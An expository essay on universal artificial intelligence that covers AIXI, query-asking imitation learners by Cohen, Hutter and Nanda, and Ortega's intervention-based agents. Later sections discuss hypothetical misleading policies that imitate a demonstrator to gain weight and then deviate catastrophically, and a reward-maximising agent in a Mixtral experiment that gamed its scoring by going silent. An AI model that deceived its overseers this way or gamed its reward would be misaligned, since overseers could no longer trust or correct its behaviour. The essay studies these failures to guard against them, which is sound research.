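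Chernov and colleagues showed that when f has many possible answers, any learner that is told only "right" or "wrong" may make about 2^K(f) mistakes. In an example that Hutter calls OnlyOne, f gives the same answer to every question, and that answer could be any of N strings of about equal complexity. A learner that is shown the true answer makes one mistake. A learner that is told only "wrong" has to try the strings one by one, and for any order, some f makes it fail N - 1 times. If N is 2^20, that is 1,048,575 mistakes for a function of roughly 20 bits. So the exponential bound isn't a defect of AIXI when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong".

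Rewards can be scarcer still. Hutter considers an agent that plays a game repeatedly and is told only whether it won, lost or drew. Each result carries at most log2 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the agent would need at least about 630 rounds to learn a game that takes 1,000 bits to describe. A beginner nearly always loses, which makes each result less informative. If the agent wins one round in a hundred and never draws, each result carries about 0.08 bits, and the agent would need more than 12,000 rounds. Hutter suggests having a teacher grade each move and raise the standard as the agent improves, so that about half the moves count as good. Each grade would then carry close to one bit.

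### Learning from examples

A teacher can also show the agent what to do. Suppose the environment presents pairs (x, f(x)) and occasionally an x with f(x) missing. The agent earns a reward of 1 for supplying the missing value correctly. Hutter compares this to pointing at trees and telling a child "this is a tree", then pointing at another tree and asking what it is.

In arguing that AIXI would learn quickly from examples, Hutter separates what the examples teach from what the rewards teach. A short program that reproduces a long list of examples has to contain f in some form, since otherwise it would need to store every answer separately. So the mixture learns f from the examples, without any rewards. The rewards only have to teach AIXI to find the question and output its answer, which takes a constant number of bits however complex f is. If the environment never shows any answers, the rewards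 have to convey all K(f) bits.

This argument seems right within its limits, and it explains how an agent built only for reward can benefit from a teacher. But Hutter presents it as motivation, not as a proof. It depends on the assumptions that the examples come from a computable distribution and that the agent's own actions don't interfere with how programs encode the examples.

The first assumption matters because, when the questions follow no computable pattern, a predictor that also models them can have error probabilities on the answers that add up to infinity. Lattimore and colleagues had left open whether this could happen. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that it can, even for the rule "repeat the bit". Each error probability still tends to 0, and the squared errors have a finite sum. But the paper's bound on that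 sum grows exponentially with the length of the program for the rule. The bound is polynomial if the program must run within a fixed computable time limit.

AIXI's mixture models the questions too, so a teacher who picked examples without any computable pattern could probably cause it similar trouble.

### Choosing the inputs

In the third version, the agent picks the inputs and tries to find one that makes f low. Hutter's examples include finding a cheap way to build a car, a molecule that tastes like strawberry, and a painting that a particular person will like. Nobody can write down f for the painting, so the agent can only show the person paintings and see how they react.

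An agent that always picks the input with the lowest expected value does badly here. Let f have two inputs, 0 and 1, and let each value be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. Both inputs have an expected value of 2.5. Suppose the agent tries 0 first and finds that f(0) is 2. The expected value of f(1) is still 2.5, which is worse than 2, so the agent keeps picking 0 forever and never finds out whether f(1) is 1.

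Looking ahead fixes this. Suppose the agent has T guesses left and its goal is the lowest total. Staying with 0 gives 2T. Trying 1 once gives 2.5 on average, and after that the agent can use whichever input gave the lower value, which averages 1.75. The expected total is then 2.5 + 1.75(T - 1), which is less than 2T when T is more than 3. So the agent should try 1 if it has at least four guesses left, and otherwise stay with 0.

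Hutter proves something similar for a minimiser that uses the universal mixture over functions. As the number of guesses grows, it tries every input if there are finitely many, and ever more of them otherwise. Suppose it stopped at some finite set of inputs. Testing a new input once has a limited expected loss. The mixture always leaves some chance that the new value is lower than the best so far, in which case the agent would benefit on every remaining guess. With enough guesses left, the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss, so the agent would test the new input. The proof does not establish how good the guesses are.

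This minimiser has its task built in, whereas AIXI has to learn the task from rewards. The difference matters if only the last guess counts. The minimiser then tries a new input every time and outputs the best one it found. AIXI would see a value of f after each guess but get no reward until the end, so it couldn't learn that low values are good. To learn this, it would have to minimise many functions in turn, with a reward after each.

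AIXI has no separate rule for when to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AIXI resolves the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward implicitly. The calculation with T guesses shows how this works, since the agent explores when it expects the information to bring more reward later than it gives up now. This doesn't settle whether AIXI explores enough, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that under some universal priors AIXI never comes to act optimally.

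### Why acting does not reduce to predicting

In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) argues that good prediction is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, because theories of prediction assume that a forecast doesn't change what happens. Hutter identifies two places where a guarantee for prediction doesn't carry over to action.

An agent's actions can be irreversible. In one of the two environments in Hutter's HeavenHell example, taking action 0 first leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle, and taking action 1 first leads to no reward ever. In the other, the effects are swapped. The agent has no information when it makes this choice, so either action leaves it with no reward in one of the environments. Both environments have very short programs. Lost reward therefore has no bound that depends only on program length, unlike the number of errors in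 Solomonoff induction.

Hutter proposes a more lenient measure, which counts bad decisions but ignores how much reward each one loses. An agent that lands in hell has made only one bad decision, because all its later actions are equally good. He claims that by this measure AIXI's share of bad decisions tends to 0 in every "relevant" environment, but he doesn't define "relevant" precisely enough to test the claim. By 2009 Hutter was writing that AIXI still lacked a convincing notion of optimality, and that its convergence results were much weaker than those for passive prediction.

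The other difficulty is that the mixture's forecasts converge only for the actions the agent takes. The shortsighted minimiser, for example, keeps choosing 0, and f(0) is always 2. From its second guess onward, it perfectly predicts the value it will see, but its forecast for f(1) never improves. Choosing well requires comparing the available actions, and an agent that predicts its own experience perfectly can still be badly wrong about the ones it doesn't take.

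### What a query is worth

The four functions from the first section show how far a learner that seeks reward can differ from one that seeks knowledge. Their weights are 8/15 for A (always 0), 4/15 for B (1 if x is odd), 2/15 for C (1 if x is at least 4) and 1/15 for D (1 only at 5). Suppose the agent may first ask f one question of its choice without losing any reward. The environment then draws a question uniformly at random from 0 to 7, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it answers correctly.

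Without a query, the agent gives the more probable answer to whichever question it is asked. It is certain to be right on questions 0 and 2. Its chance of being right is 11/15 on 1 and 3, 13/15 on 4 and 6, 8/15 on 5, and 9/15 on 7. Its average chance over the eight questions is 95/120, or about 79%.

Now let it ask 5. With probability 8/15 the answer is 0, only A remains, and the agent can't go wrong. With probability 7/15 the answer is 1, which leaves B, C and D with weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The agent's average chance of being right is then 45/56. Its overall accuracy is

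8/15 + 7/15 × 45/56 = 109/120.

If it asks 1, the answer is 1 with probability 4/15, and only B remains. Otherwise A, C and D remain with weights 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11, and the average chance of being right is 79/88. The overall accuracy is

4/15 + 11/15 × 79/88 = 111/120.

Asking 3 or 7 also gives 111/120. An agent using AIXI's formula with only these four hypotheses would therefore ask 1, 3 or 7, not 5.

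A learner seeking knowledge would still start with query 5, because its answer splits the weights most evenly. The standard measure of a query's information is the expected drop in uncertainty about f. For deterministic functions, this equals the uncertainty about the answer, which is largest when the two possible answers are equally likely.

| First query | Information (bits) | Expected accuracy on the rewarded question | Average number of queries to identify f |
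|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.997 | 109/120 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.971 | 111/120 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.837 | 111/120 | 1.93 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.567 | 103/120 | 2.20 |
| 0 or 2 | 0 | 95/120 | 2.67 |

The reason is that some confusions lose more reward than others. After its query, the agent gives the answers of the most likely remaining function. If f is C, it loses four of the eight questions whether it asked 1, 3, 5 or 7. The difference arises when f is D. If the agent asked 5, it then gives B's answers, which differ from D's on three questions. If it asked 1, 3 or 7, it gives A's answers, which differ from D's only on question 5. Telling A from D therefore provides information but very little reward.

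The gap can be much wider. Suppose the rewarded question is always 4. Before any query, the agent should answer 0, which has a 13/15 chance of being right. Asking 5 gives almost a full bit of information about f but doesn't raise the expected reward, because 0 remains the better answer to 4 whatever the reply. Asking 4 gives just over half a bit and makes the agent certain of the rewarded answer.

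Catt describes a variant of AIXI, the knowledge-seeking agent, which replaces reward with expected information gain. It would ask 5 in both cases, even if no rewarded question followed. AIXI's decision to ask depends on how much reward the answer will bring. The best query raises its accuracy by 16/120. If each query reduced AIXI's reward by as much as one right answer adds, asking would increase its expected total reward only if at least eight rewarded questions followed, assuming the agent learned nothing more about f along the way.

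## Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's view: imitate, and ask when unsure

AIXI asks a question only if it expects the answer to bring enough reward. Cohen and colleagues' agent instead aims to imitate a demonstrator, so that events unfold much as they would if the demonstrator were in charge. It asks when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do.

A perfect imitator can do no more than its demonstrator, which limits its usefulness, but its advantage is safety. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a learner that gained such control would be imitating humans very badly. No similar argument applies to an agent that maximises reward.

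### When a mistake changes what follows

A limit of K(f) mistakes over an unlimited run is a strong guarantee in a quiz, but that many mistakes could be ruinous when outputs affect the world. Cohen and colleagues give the example of imitating a sales representative who emails potential clients. One bad email may lose a client for good. Even if it doesn't, the client's reply may put the learner in a situation that the demonstrator would never have got into. The learner then has nothing to copy, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

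Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell on how such errors build up in tasks that restart after T steps. Suppose an imitator is wrong with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator meets. On a quiz of T questions, it would make about Tε mistakes. If its actions affect what happens next, one mistake can make it wrong at every remaining step, and the upper limit on the expected number of mistakes rises to T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that limit is 10 mistakes, compared with about 0.1 on the quiz.

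Earlier theory dealt with this by letting the learner restart many times. Cohen and colleagues allow no restarts, even for training. They assume nothing about the environment, since an imitator doesn't have to predict it. The demonstrator's choices may be random and depend on everything that has happened.

### The algorithm

1. Start with a countable class of policies that the demonstrator might have, and give each a positive prior weight. One option is to include every policy that a program can compute, with weights proportional to 2^-(program length). If the class contains only programs that run in linear time, the imitator itself is computable.
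2. After each action that the demonstrator chose, update the policies' weights by Bayes' rule. The imitator's own actions change nothing.
3. Rank the policies by weight. Keep the nth policy if its weight is at least α times the total weight of the top n, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks.
4. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it. The imitator takes the action with that probability.
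5. If the kept policies disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator queries, and the demonstrator chooses the action.

Step 3 never keeps more than 1/α policies, because the nth policy has at most 1/n of the total weight of the top n. A smaller α keeps more policies, so the imitator asks more often.

Suppose there are two actions and two kept policies. One policy gives the actions probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.5. The lowest probabilities for the two actions are 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8, so the imitator queries with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the first policy is the true one, the second action happens with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, compared with 0.3 if the demonstrator acted alone.

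### The four functions again

The functions A, B, C and D from the first section can serve as policies, with the question as the observation and the answer as the action. Their weights are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. Suppose the demonstrator follows D, which gives 1 only at 5, and the questions arrive in the same order as before.

| Question | Kept at α = 1/20 | What the imitator does | Kept at α = 1/8 | What the imitator does |
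|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | Answers 0 | A, B, C | Answers 0 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | Answers 0 | A, B, C | Answers 0 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | Asks, and sees 0 | A, B, C | Asks, and sees 0 |
| 1 | A, B, D | Asks, and sees 0 | A, B | Asks, and sees 0 |
| 5 | A, D | Asks, and sees 1 | A | Answers 0, which is wrong |

At α = 1/20 the imitator asks three times and makes no mistakes. Solomonoff's predictor was wrong once on these questions, at 5, and learned from the mistake because it then received the right answer.

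At α = 1/8 the imitator leaves out D from the start. D's share rises to 1/9 after questions 4 and 1, still too low to be included. Only A remains, so there is no disagreement at question 5, and the imitator answers wrongly without asking. It will repeat this mistake forever, because it learns only when it asks, and with only A left it never asks again.

### What the theorems guarantee

All five of the main theorems assume that the demonstrator's true policy is in the class. Let w be the prior weight of that policy, and let

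S = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

| Theorem | Quantity | Bound | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected sum, over all steps, of the cube of the query probability | S | None |
| 2 | Chance that the true policy ever leaves the kept set | α/w | None |
| 3 | Expected sum of the cube of the total difference between the imitator's and the demonstrator's action probabilities | S / (1 - α/w) | α < w, and the true policy stays in the set |
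| 4 | Relative entropy of the imitator's first t steps from the demonstrator's | S^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 - α/w)² - ln(1 - α/w) | As for Theorem 3, plus fairness |
| 5 | Chance that an event happens within t steps and the true policy stays in the set, if the event has probability p under the demonstrator | t²S / [ln(t²S/(27p)) - 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) S^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³ | Fairness |

Fairness means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. Without it, a client could leave after learning that a machine wrote the email, no matter how good the imitation was.

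Theorem 2 shows how to choose α. The true policy stays in the set whenever its weight is at least α, because the total weight of the policies above it can't exceed 1. Its weight can fall if a random demonstrator happens to make unusual choices. But the expected value of 1/weight never rises above its starting value, 1/w, so the chance that the weight ever falls to α is at most α/w. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. The designer has to guess w because they don't know the true policy.

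Under Theorem 1, the query probability tends to 0, but the theorem allows infinitely many queries. For example, a query probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy it and produce about 2,000 queries in the first million steps. The bound is on the cubes of the query probabilities because the imitator gets evidence only when it asks. A predictor that saw every action would have a bound on the squared disagreement between its leading hypotheses. The imitator sees the demonstrator's action only with the query probability, so each squared term is multiplied by that probability, which gives a cube.

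These bounds are very loose. Since α has to be below w, S grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. For a demonstrator with a 20-bit program, 1/w⁴ is about 10^24, while Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 20 mistakes on a 20-bit function. With the four functions and α = 1/20, S is about 6 million, but the imitator can ask at most three times, because each query rules out at least one function. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof would remove it.

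They suggest the designer could begin with a long run of consecutive queries and use the resulting weights as the new prior. If half the policies are wrong about each early action, the true policy's weight doubles each time. If only one policy is wrong at each step, the true policy's weight hardly rises.

Theorems 4 and 5 rest on a simple inequality. While the true policy is in the set, the lowest probability for an action is at most the demonstrator's own probability for it. A query adds at most the query probability times the demonstrator's probability. So

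imitator's probability of an action ≤ (1 + query probability) × demonstrator's probability.

In the example with two policies, the second action reached this limit exactly, since 0.36 = 1.2 × 0.3. The imitator also gives probability 0 to any action the demonstrator would never take. This guarantee, the most valuable in the paper, holds for the whole run with probability at least 1 - α/w.

Theorem 5 is much weaker for events that are merely unlikely under the demonstrator. Even the sharper inequality behind it gives a probability bound below 1 only when p is less than e^-(t²S)^(1/3). For the four functions at α = 1/20, p would have to be below about 10^-365 over just ten steps.

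The assumption that the true policy is in the class is more troubling than the loose constants. Solomonoff's log-loss bound is still useful when no program computes f, because the mixture does nearly as well as the best program available. The imitator has no such guarantee if the true policy is missing. Every policy it keeps might then give high probability to an action that the demonstrator would never take, and the imitator would take it without asking. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a program will never match a real demonstrator exactly. They think it plausible that an approximate match would be enough, but haven't proved it.

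### Half a million policies at a travel agency

Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on a small simulated problem. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. A recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the demonstrator says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, or 3^12 = 531,441 possible policies.

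A client quits for good once some other set of probabilities fits the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own. Some clients always want a Michelin star, so they would quit after a single recommendation of a restaurant without one.

With α set to 10^-14, the imitator made an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 32,768 steps across 20 random seeds, and no client quit. On most steps no client needs anything, and every policy then takes the same action, which is to do nothing. The clients make about 12,300 requests in a run of this length, so the demonstrator handled roughly 4% of them.

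At step 1,000, for example, the imitator's best-supported policy gave one recommendation for the second client a probability of 0.22, but another policy the imitator had kept gave it 0.11, so the imitator cautiously used the lower value.

This result is much better than the theory guarantees. If all the policies start with equal weights, S is about 2 × 10^50. But the problem is also easy, because the true policy is in the class by construction and ordinary requests soon distinguish it from the alternatives. None of the alternatives matches the demonstrator perfectly for a long time and then diverges.

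### Policies that copy and then switch

A class that contains every program has many such policies. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) construct them by adding an instruction to any policy to behave differently once some new event has happened. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the altered policy starts with at least about 2^-20 of the original's weight. The ratio between their weights stays the same until the event occurs, because the two policies give identical predictions up to that point.

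An imitator that samples its actions from the whole universal mixture would therefore give some probability to a switch, however long it had watched the demonstrator. More data help only when they include a simple event that hadn't happened before. Progress is extremely slow because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

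A one-in-a-million chance of switching to new behaviour may be acceptable if the imitator only samples. The danger is greater when a second agent maximises reward and only has to stay close to the imitator. If closeness means a limit on relative entropy, switching adds about 20 bits to the relative entropy once, and the agent can then follow the new behaviour indefinitely.

The 2024 paper includes an experiment that uses the language model Mixtral as the imitator. The researchers trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They let the agent depart from Mixtral by 20 nats, or about 29 bits, per conversation. The agent used most of this allowance early on and then said nothing, because the student's empty replies reliably received a middling score. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 would look like that.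 The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple, uncharacteristic behaviour with a small, one-off departure from the imitator's predictions, but it doesn't test the universal mixture.

Taking the lowest probability over the kept policies removes this problem in theory. While the true policy is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent within 20 bits of the imitator is also within 20 bits of the demonstrator. There may be no action that is close enough, and the agent then has to ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda know of no practical way to approximate this imitator.

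### How many queries misleading policies can cause

Some programs in the class might simulate intelligent agents with goals of their own. Such an agent could predict the demonstrator correctly for years to gain weight, then give a false prediction when it would have the greatest effect. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which Cohen posted as michaelcohen (2021) on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, presented the imitator as a way to limit what these agents could achieve. Commenters mostly accepted that the imitator would be safe under its assumptions. The main dispute was over how often it would have to ask.

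Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a hard case with N equally weighted hypotheses about a deterministic human, only one of them true. The learner faces N decisions. On one of them, which the learner can't identify in advance, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis makes a different prediction from the rest. Since the learner can't tell whether the odd one out is the true hypothesis, it has to ask the human nearly every time.

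A predictor that followed the majority would make at most one mistake in this case, but that mistake would be disastrous for anyone acting on the predictions. Avoiding it takes about N queries. Christiano thought that the true hypothesis about a human might have a prior weight below 2^(-10^14), in which case making N queries would be impossible.

Cohen agreed that the number of queries could grow in proportion to 1/w, and added that the bound in the paper was worse. But he called the case "pretty preposterous" as a description of real learning. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, most of the policies that outweigh the true one will have predicted some other paragraph. As long as each query removes a large share of the false weight, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The slow phase begins when the remaining rivals are all capable of predicting correctly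 and are choosing when to err. By then the relevant number is the ratio

r = (prior weight of misleading policies) / (prior weight of the true policy).

Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm with this behaviour for deterministic policies and two possible actions. It assumes that the true policy has a prior weight of at least δ and that the misleading ones have a total weight of at most ε. The algorithm discards every policy with a weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining policies that favour each action. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or the other is zero, it takes the action with the larger total, because the misleading policies can't have changed which action leads. Otherwise it asks.

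Whenever this learner asks, the two totals are within ε of each other, so the answer removes about half the weight. After roughly log2(1/ε) queries, about ε of the weight remains. Each later query removes at least one policy with a weight of at least δ, so at most about ε/δ more can follow. With ε = 1/1,000 and δ = 1/1,000,000, the learner would ask about 10 times, then at most about 1,000 more.

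Kosoy's sketch assumes that any mixture without misleading policies is safe, and that asking never makes a safe situation dangerous. Christiano accepted that the sketch settled the number of queries for deterministic humans, and expected something like (ε/δ)² for random ones. He listed three remaining problems. First, an efficient learner would probably run only one hypothesis most of the time, and running enough hypotheses to compare them could multiply the computation it needs by ε/δ. Second, stopping to ask might itself be unsafe if all the well-behaved systems stopped at once. Third, ε/δ might be enormous. If a model of a human takes a trillion bits, it wouldn't be surprising for the shortest honest model to be 100 bits longer than the shortest misleading one. That difference is only one part in ten billion, but it makes ε/δ about 2^100, or 10^30. Answering that many queries at a billion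 a second would take a demonstrator about 40 trillion years.

### Whether misleading programs are shorter

Cohen instead expected the honest program to be shorter than the misleading one. A misleading program has to compute what the demonstrator would do and then compute when to give a false prediction. The first part alone is an honest program.

Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the program that contains it, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. For example, a simple program might describe a simple world in which intelligent agents evolve, and those agents might work out a detailed model of the human that would take far more bits to write down directly. One could try to extract the agents' reasoning and use it as an honest program, but Christiano thought the main question was whether this would work. If it always worked, the learner could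 use the shortest program without asking anyone.

Cohen and Hutter return to Christiano's argument in their 2025 paper. In their reconstruction, agents in some other world choose our world at random from those that seem important and easy to exploit, and produce data that match ours. Cohen and Hutter object that a program could sample from the same set of worlds directly. It would need the same information about which world to pick and where in it the data come from, but it wouldn't need the agents. They conclude that the direct program is simpler and would receive more weight.

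This reply would be strong if the set of worlds were easy to describe. But the agents might need a great deal of reasoning to discover which worlds are "important and easy to exploit", and describing the agents could then be the shortest way to specify those worlds. Cohen and Hutter say that such agents would have to accept a demanding scheme with a remote and unverifiable payoff, and the extra bits needed to specify that willingness count against the hypothesis. Nobody has calculated any of these description lengths, so neither side has shown whether r is below 1 or above 2^100.

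### Whether misleading policies would err together

Cohen also had an argument that doesn't depend on program length. A single query can remove every policy that makes a false prediction at that moment. Misleading policies could exhaust the demonstrator only by spreading out their errors, but each would prefer to err at one of the few moments when an error matters most, because erring at another time would help only the other policies.

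Christiano answered that a competent agent wouldn't deviate at a moment when it expected the learner to ask. If the best moments were crowded, and therefore sure to trigger a query, the agent would choose a less crowded one. Cohen responded that no moment would avoid a query, because the learner asks when a policy deviates instead of guessing in advance which decisions are risky. An agent that understood the algorithm would therefore expect any deviation to trigger a query. At best, it could hope that the operators would eventually tire of answering and raise α.

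Cohen is right about safety here, provided the true policy stays in the set. But the argument doesn't show that there will be few queries, since it depends on when a vast number of hypothetical agents would choose to act. Cohen doubted that anyone could turn the argument into a theorem without assuming its conclusion.

An example from Koen Holtman, another commenter, shows why the proviso matters. He imagined 10^10 policies with equal weights that agree on everything until one moment, when all but the true one choose to kill the operator. With α = 10^-4, the imitator keeps only 10^4 policies, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. The imitator would almost certainly act without asking, as it did at question 5 with α = 1/8. With α = 10^-11, it keeps all the policies and asks. So if misleading policies outweigh the true one by a factor of 2^100, α must be below about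 2^-100, and the imitator has to compare an enormous number of policies at every step.

### Asking without a prior over programs

A learner can also decide when to ask without weighing programs. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can query a mentor and tries to maximise its chance of never causing a catastrophe. That chance is the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so a low average risk per step isn't enough. A 0.1% risk per step leaves a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

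Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep querying the mentor at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor. This is compatible with Theorem 1 because the bound S depends on the weight of the true policy. In an infinite class that weight can be arbitrarily small, so no single bound covers every demonstrator.

They avoid the impossibility result by restricting the mentor's policy to classes that a learner could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. The extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate of queries then both tend to 0. Their proof also assumes that if the mentor's action was safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar input. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same idea in a simple rule, under which the agent acts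 for itself in states close to those it has already asked about and asks in the others.

This approach doesn't require estimating the weight of misleading programs, but the agent can learn only rules under which similar inputs require similar actions. Function D is a poor fit because it gives 0 at 4 and 6 but 1 at 5. If a wrong answer at 5 were catastrophic, an agent that treated neighbouring numbers as similar could ask about 4 and 6 and still fail at 5.

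## Ortega's view: acting as the continuation of a pattern

Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks for help when its leading hypotheses make different predictions. In Pedro Ortega's theory, published in March 2026, a coin flip decides whether the agent supplies each answer itself, and the agent learns from the answers it doesn't supply.

Ortega wants to base the theory of agents on inference instead of reward. He argues that people learn much of their behaviour from others. A child learns how to apologise, when to take turns and what counts as rude by watching and listening to other people, often without anything resembling a score. After enough examples, the child can continue the pattern. Ortega's agent does this with a universal mixture. It predicts what should come next in its history and, when it is its turn to act, outputs that prediction.

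### Programs that write both sides

The agent and the world alternately add symbols to a single stream, and each program in the mixture predicts the symbols from both. AIXI's programs take actions only as input, but Ortega's must also predict them, because an agent that acts by continuing a pattern needs hypotheses that can produce actions.

This allows an error that AIXI can't make. A hypothesis can gain weight by predicting actions well, even when those actions are the agent's own.

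### How a learner comes to believe its own guesses

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a minimal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The learner has a perfect model of this expert but doesn't know where the prize is, so it has two equally likely hypotheses:

- H1: the prize is in box 1, and the expert opens box 1.
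- H2: the prize is in box 2, and the expert opens box 2.

To imitate the expert, the learner samples a box from the mixture and gets, say, box 1. If it now applies Bayes' rule to its own choice as though the expert had made it, then

weight of H1 = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

The learner is certain of the prize before opening the box. If it had sampled box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there. The true chance of finding the prize is still 1/2. If the learner finds the frog instead, it cannot use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, because the only remaining hypothesis assigned the frog zero probability.

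The expert's choice would have been evidence because the expert knew where the prize was, but the learner's choice came from a random sample. The correct update therefore leaves out the factor for the action, and the probability of H1 stays at 1/2 until the learner sees what is in the box. Causal statistics calls the learner's action an *intervention*, a value set from outside that therefore carries no information about its usual causes.

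The action still matters for interpreting what follows. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, compare the agent to a statistician who generates artificial data from her own model. She would not refit the model to those data. But if she feeds them to the source she is studying, and its next output depends on them, she needs them to interpret that output.

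In general, after actions a_1 to a_t and observations o_1 to o_t, the weight of program p is proportional to

w(p) × p(o_1 | a_1) × p(o_2 | a_1 o_1 a_2) × … × p(o_t | everything before o_t),

where w(p) is p's prior weight. The probabilities that p gave to the actions don't appear. Ortega calls the resulting weights the *intervention posterior*. To act, the agent samples a program according to these weights and then samples an action from that program.

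More data don't always correct the error. Ortega and colleagues simulate a choice between five slot-machine arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If an imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, the odds that arm 3 is the best, against any other arm, should fall to a third, because a loss is three times as likely if the other arm is the best. A learner that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, so they double after a loss.

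In one of three runs with this error, the learner pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only 5 times, although arm 1 was the best. In another run it settled mostly on arm 2, and in the third it found arm 1. With the correct update, it was pulling arm 1 almost every time by the end of all three runs. Three runs are weak evidence on their own, but the doubling explains why the learner got stuck.

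The error is harmless when the observations already reveal what the expert knew. If a label marked the box that holds the prize, both updates would give the same result.

### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, derived the same way of acting for a smaller class of hypotheses. They start with a set of possible environments and an expert for each, and look for the agent that stays closest, in average relative entropy, to the expert for the true environment. If past actions are treated as interventions, the solution is unique. The agent keeps a weight for each environment, updates the weights on observations alone, samples an environment, and does what that environment's expert would do. They call this the *Bayesian control rule*.

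They prove that the agent's behaviour converges to that of the right expert if there are finitely many environments and two conditions hold. First, the evidence against false environments must not vary too much from run to run. Second, if a false environment looks the same as the true one while the right expert is choosing the actions, the false environment's expert must eventually act the same way as the right one. In simulations with ten-armed slot machines, the rule did worse early on than Gittins indices, a planning method that took several hours of advance computation, but eventually performed as well.

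Convergence can also be very slow. Suppose one environment gives a reward only after k actions A in a row, and another only after k actions B in a row. Until the first reward, the observations are the same in both, so the agent in effect chooses between A and B at random and needs about 2^k steps to get its first reward. An agent that planned ahead would try A k times and then know which environment it was in. For k = 20, it would need 20 steps instead of about a million.

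In this scheme, each environment is paired with an expert, so learning about the environment is enough to determine behaviour. Ortega's universal mixture has no such pairing. Two programs can predict the same responses from the world to every action and still produce different actions. Since the agent's own actions aren't evidence, it can't use the world's responses to distinguish the two programs. The rule that prevents self-deception therefore leaves the agent unable to learn how to act, unless it sometimes sees what someone else would have done in its place.

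### The gate

Ortega's solution resembles a lesson in which a teacher reads out questions and secretly flips a coin after each one. On heads the pupil must answer, and on tails the teacher reads out the answer. The pupil has to settle on an answer before finding out which will happen.

A random device that Ortega calls the *gate* serves as the coin. The ith answer comes from the agent with probability ρ_i and from the world with probability 1 - ρ_i. An answer from the world is an observation, so it counts as evidence.

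When the agent writes the answer, Ortega compares it with a *counterfactual target*, the answer the world would have written instead. This is what a copy of the world, made at that moment with the same history, would write. If the world's answers come from a target function f, the counterfactual target for question x is f(x), or a sample from f's probabilities if f is random.

The probability ρ_i may depend on anything in the history the agent can see, but it must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Given that history, the coin flip must be independent of the answer the world would write. The world must be one of the programs in the mixture.

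### From answers seen to answers given

The agent gets evidence only on the world's turns, but its mistakes happen on its own. Ortega's *transfer lemma* connects the two. Let Δ_i be any non-negative quantity that the history before the ith answer determines, such as the agent's chance of being wrong if it had to answer. Then

expected sum of Δ_i over the agent's turns = expected sum of ρ_i/(1 - ρ_i) × Δ_i over the world's turns.

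To prove this, we fix the history before one answer, which also fixes Δ_i and ρ_i, so only the coin flip is uncertain. The agent gets the turn with probability ρ_i, which adds ρ_i × Δ_i to the left side on average. The world gets it with probability 1 - ρ_i, which adds (1 - ρ_i) × ρ_i/(1 - ρ_i) × Δ_i to the right side on average, and this is also ρ_i × Δ_i. Averaging over histories and adding up all the turns gives the lemma.

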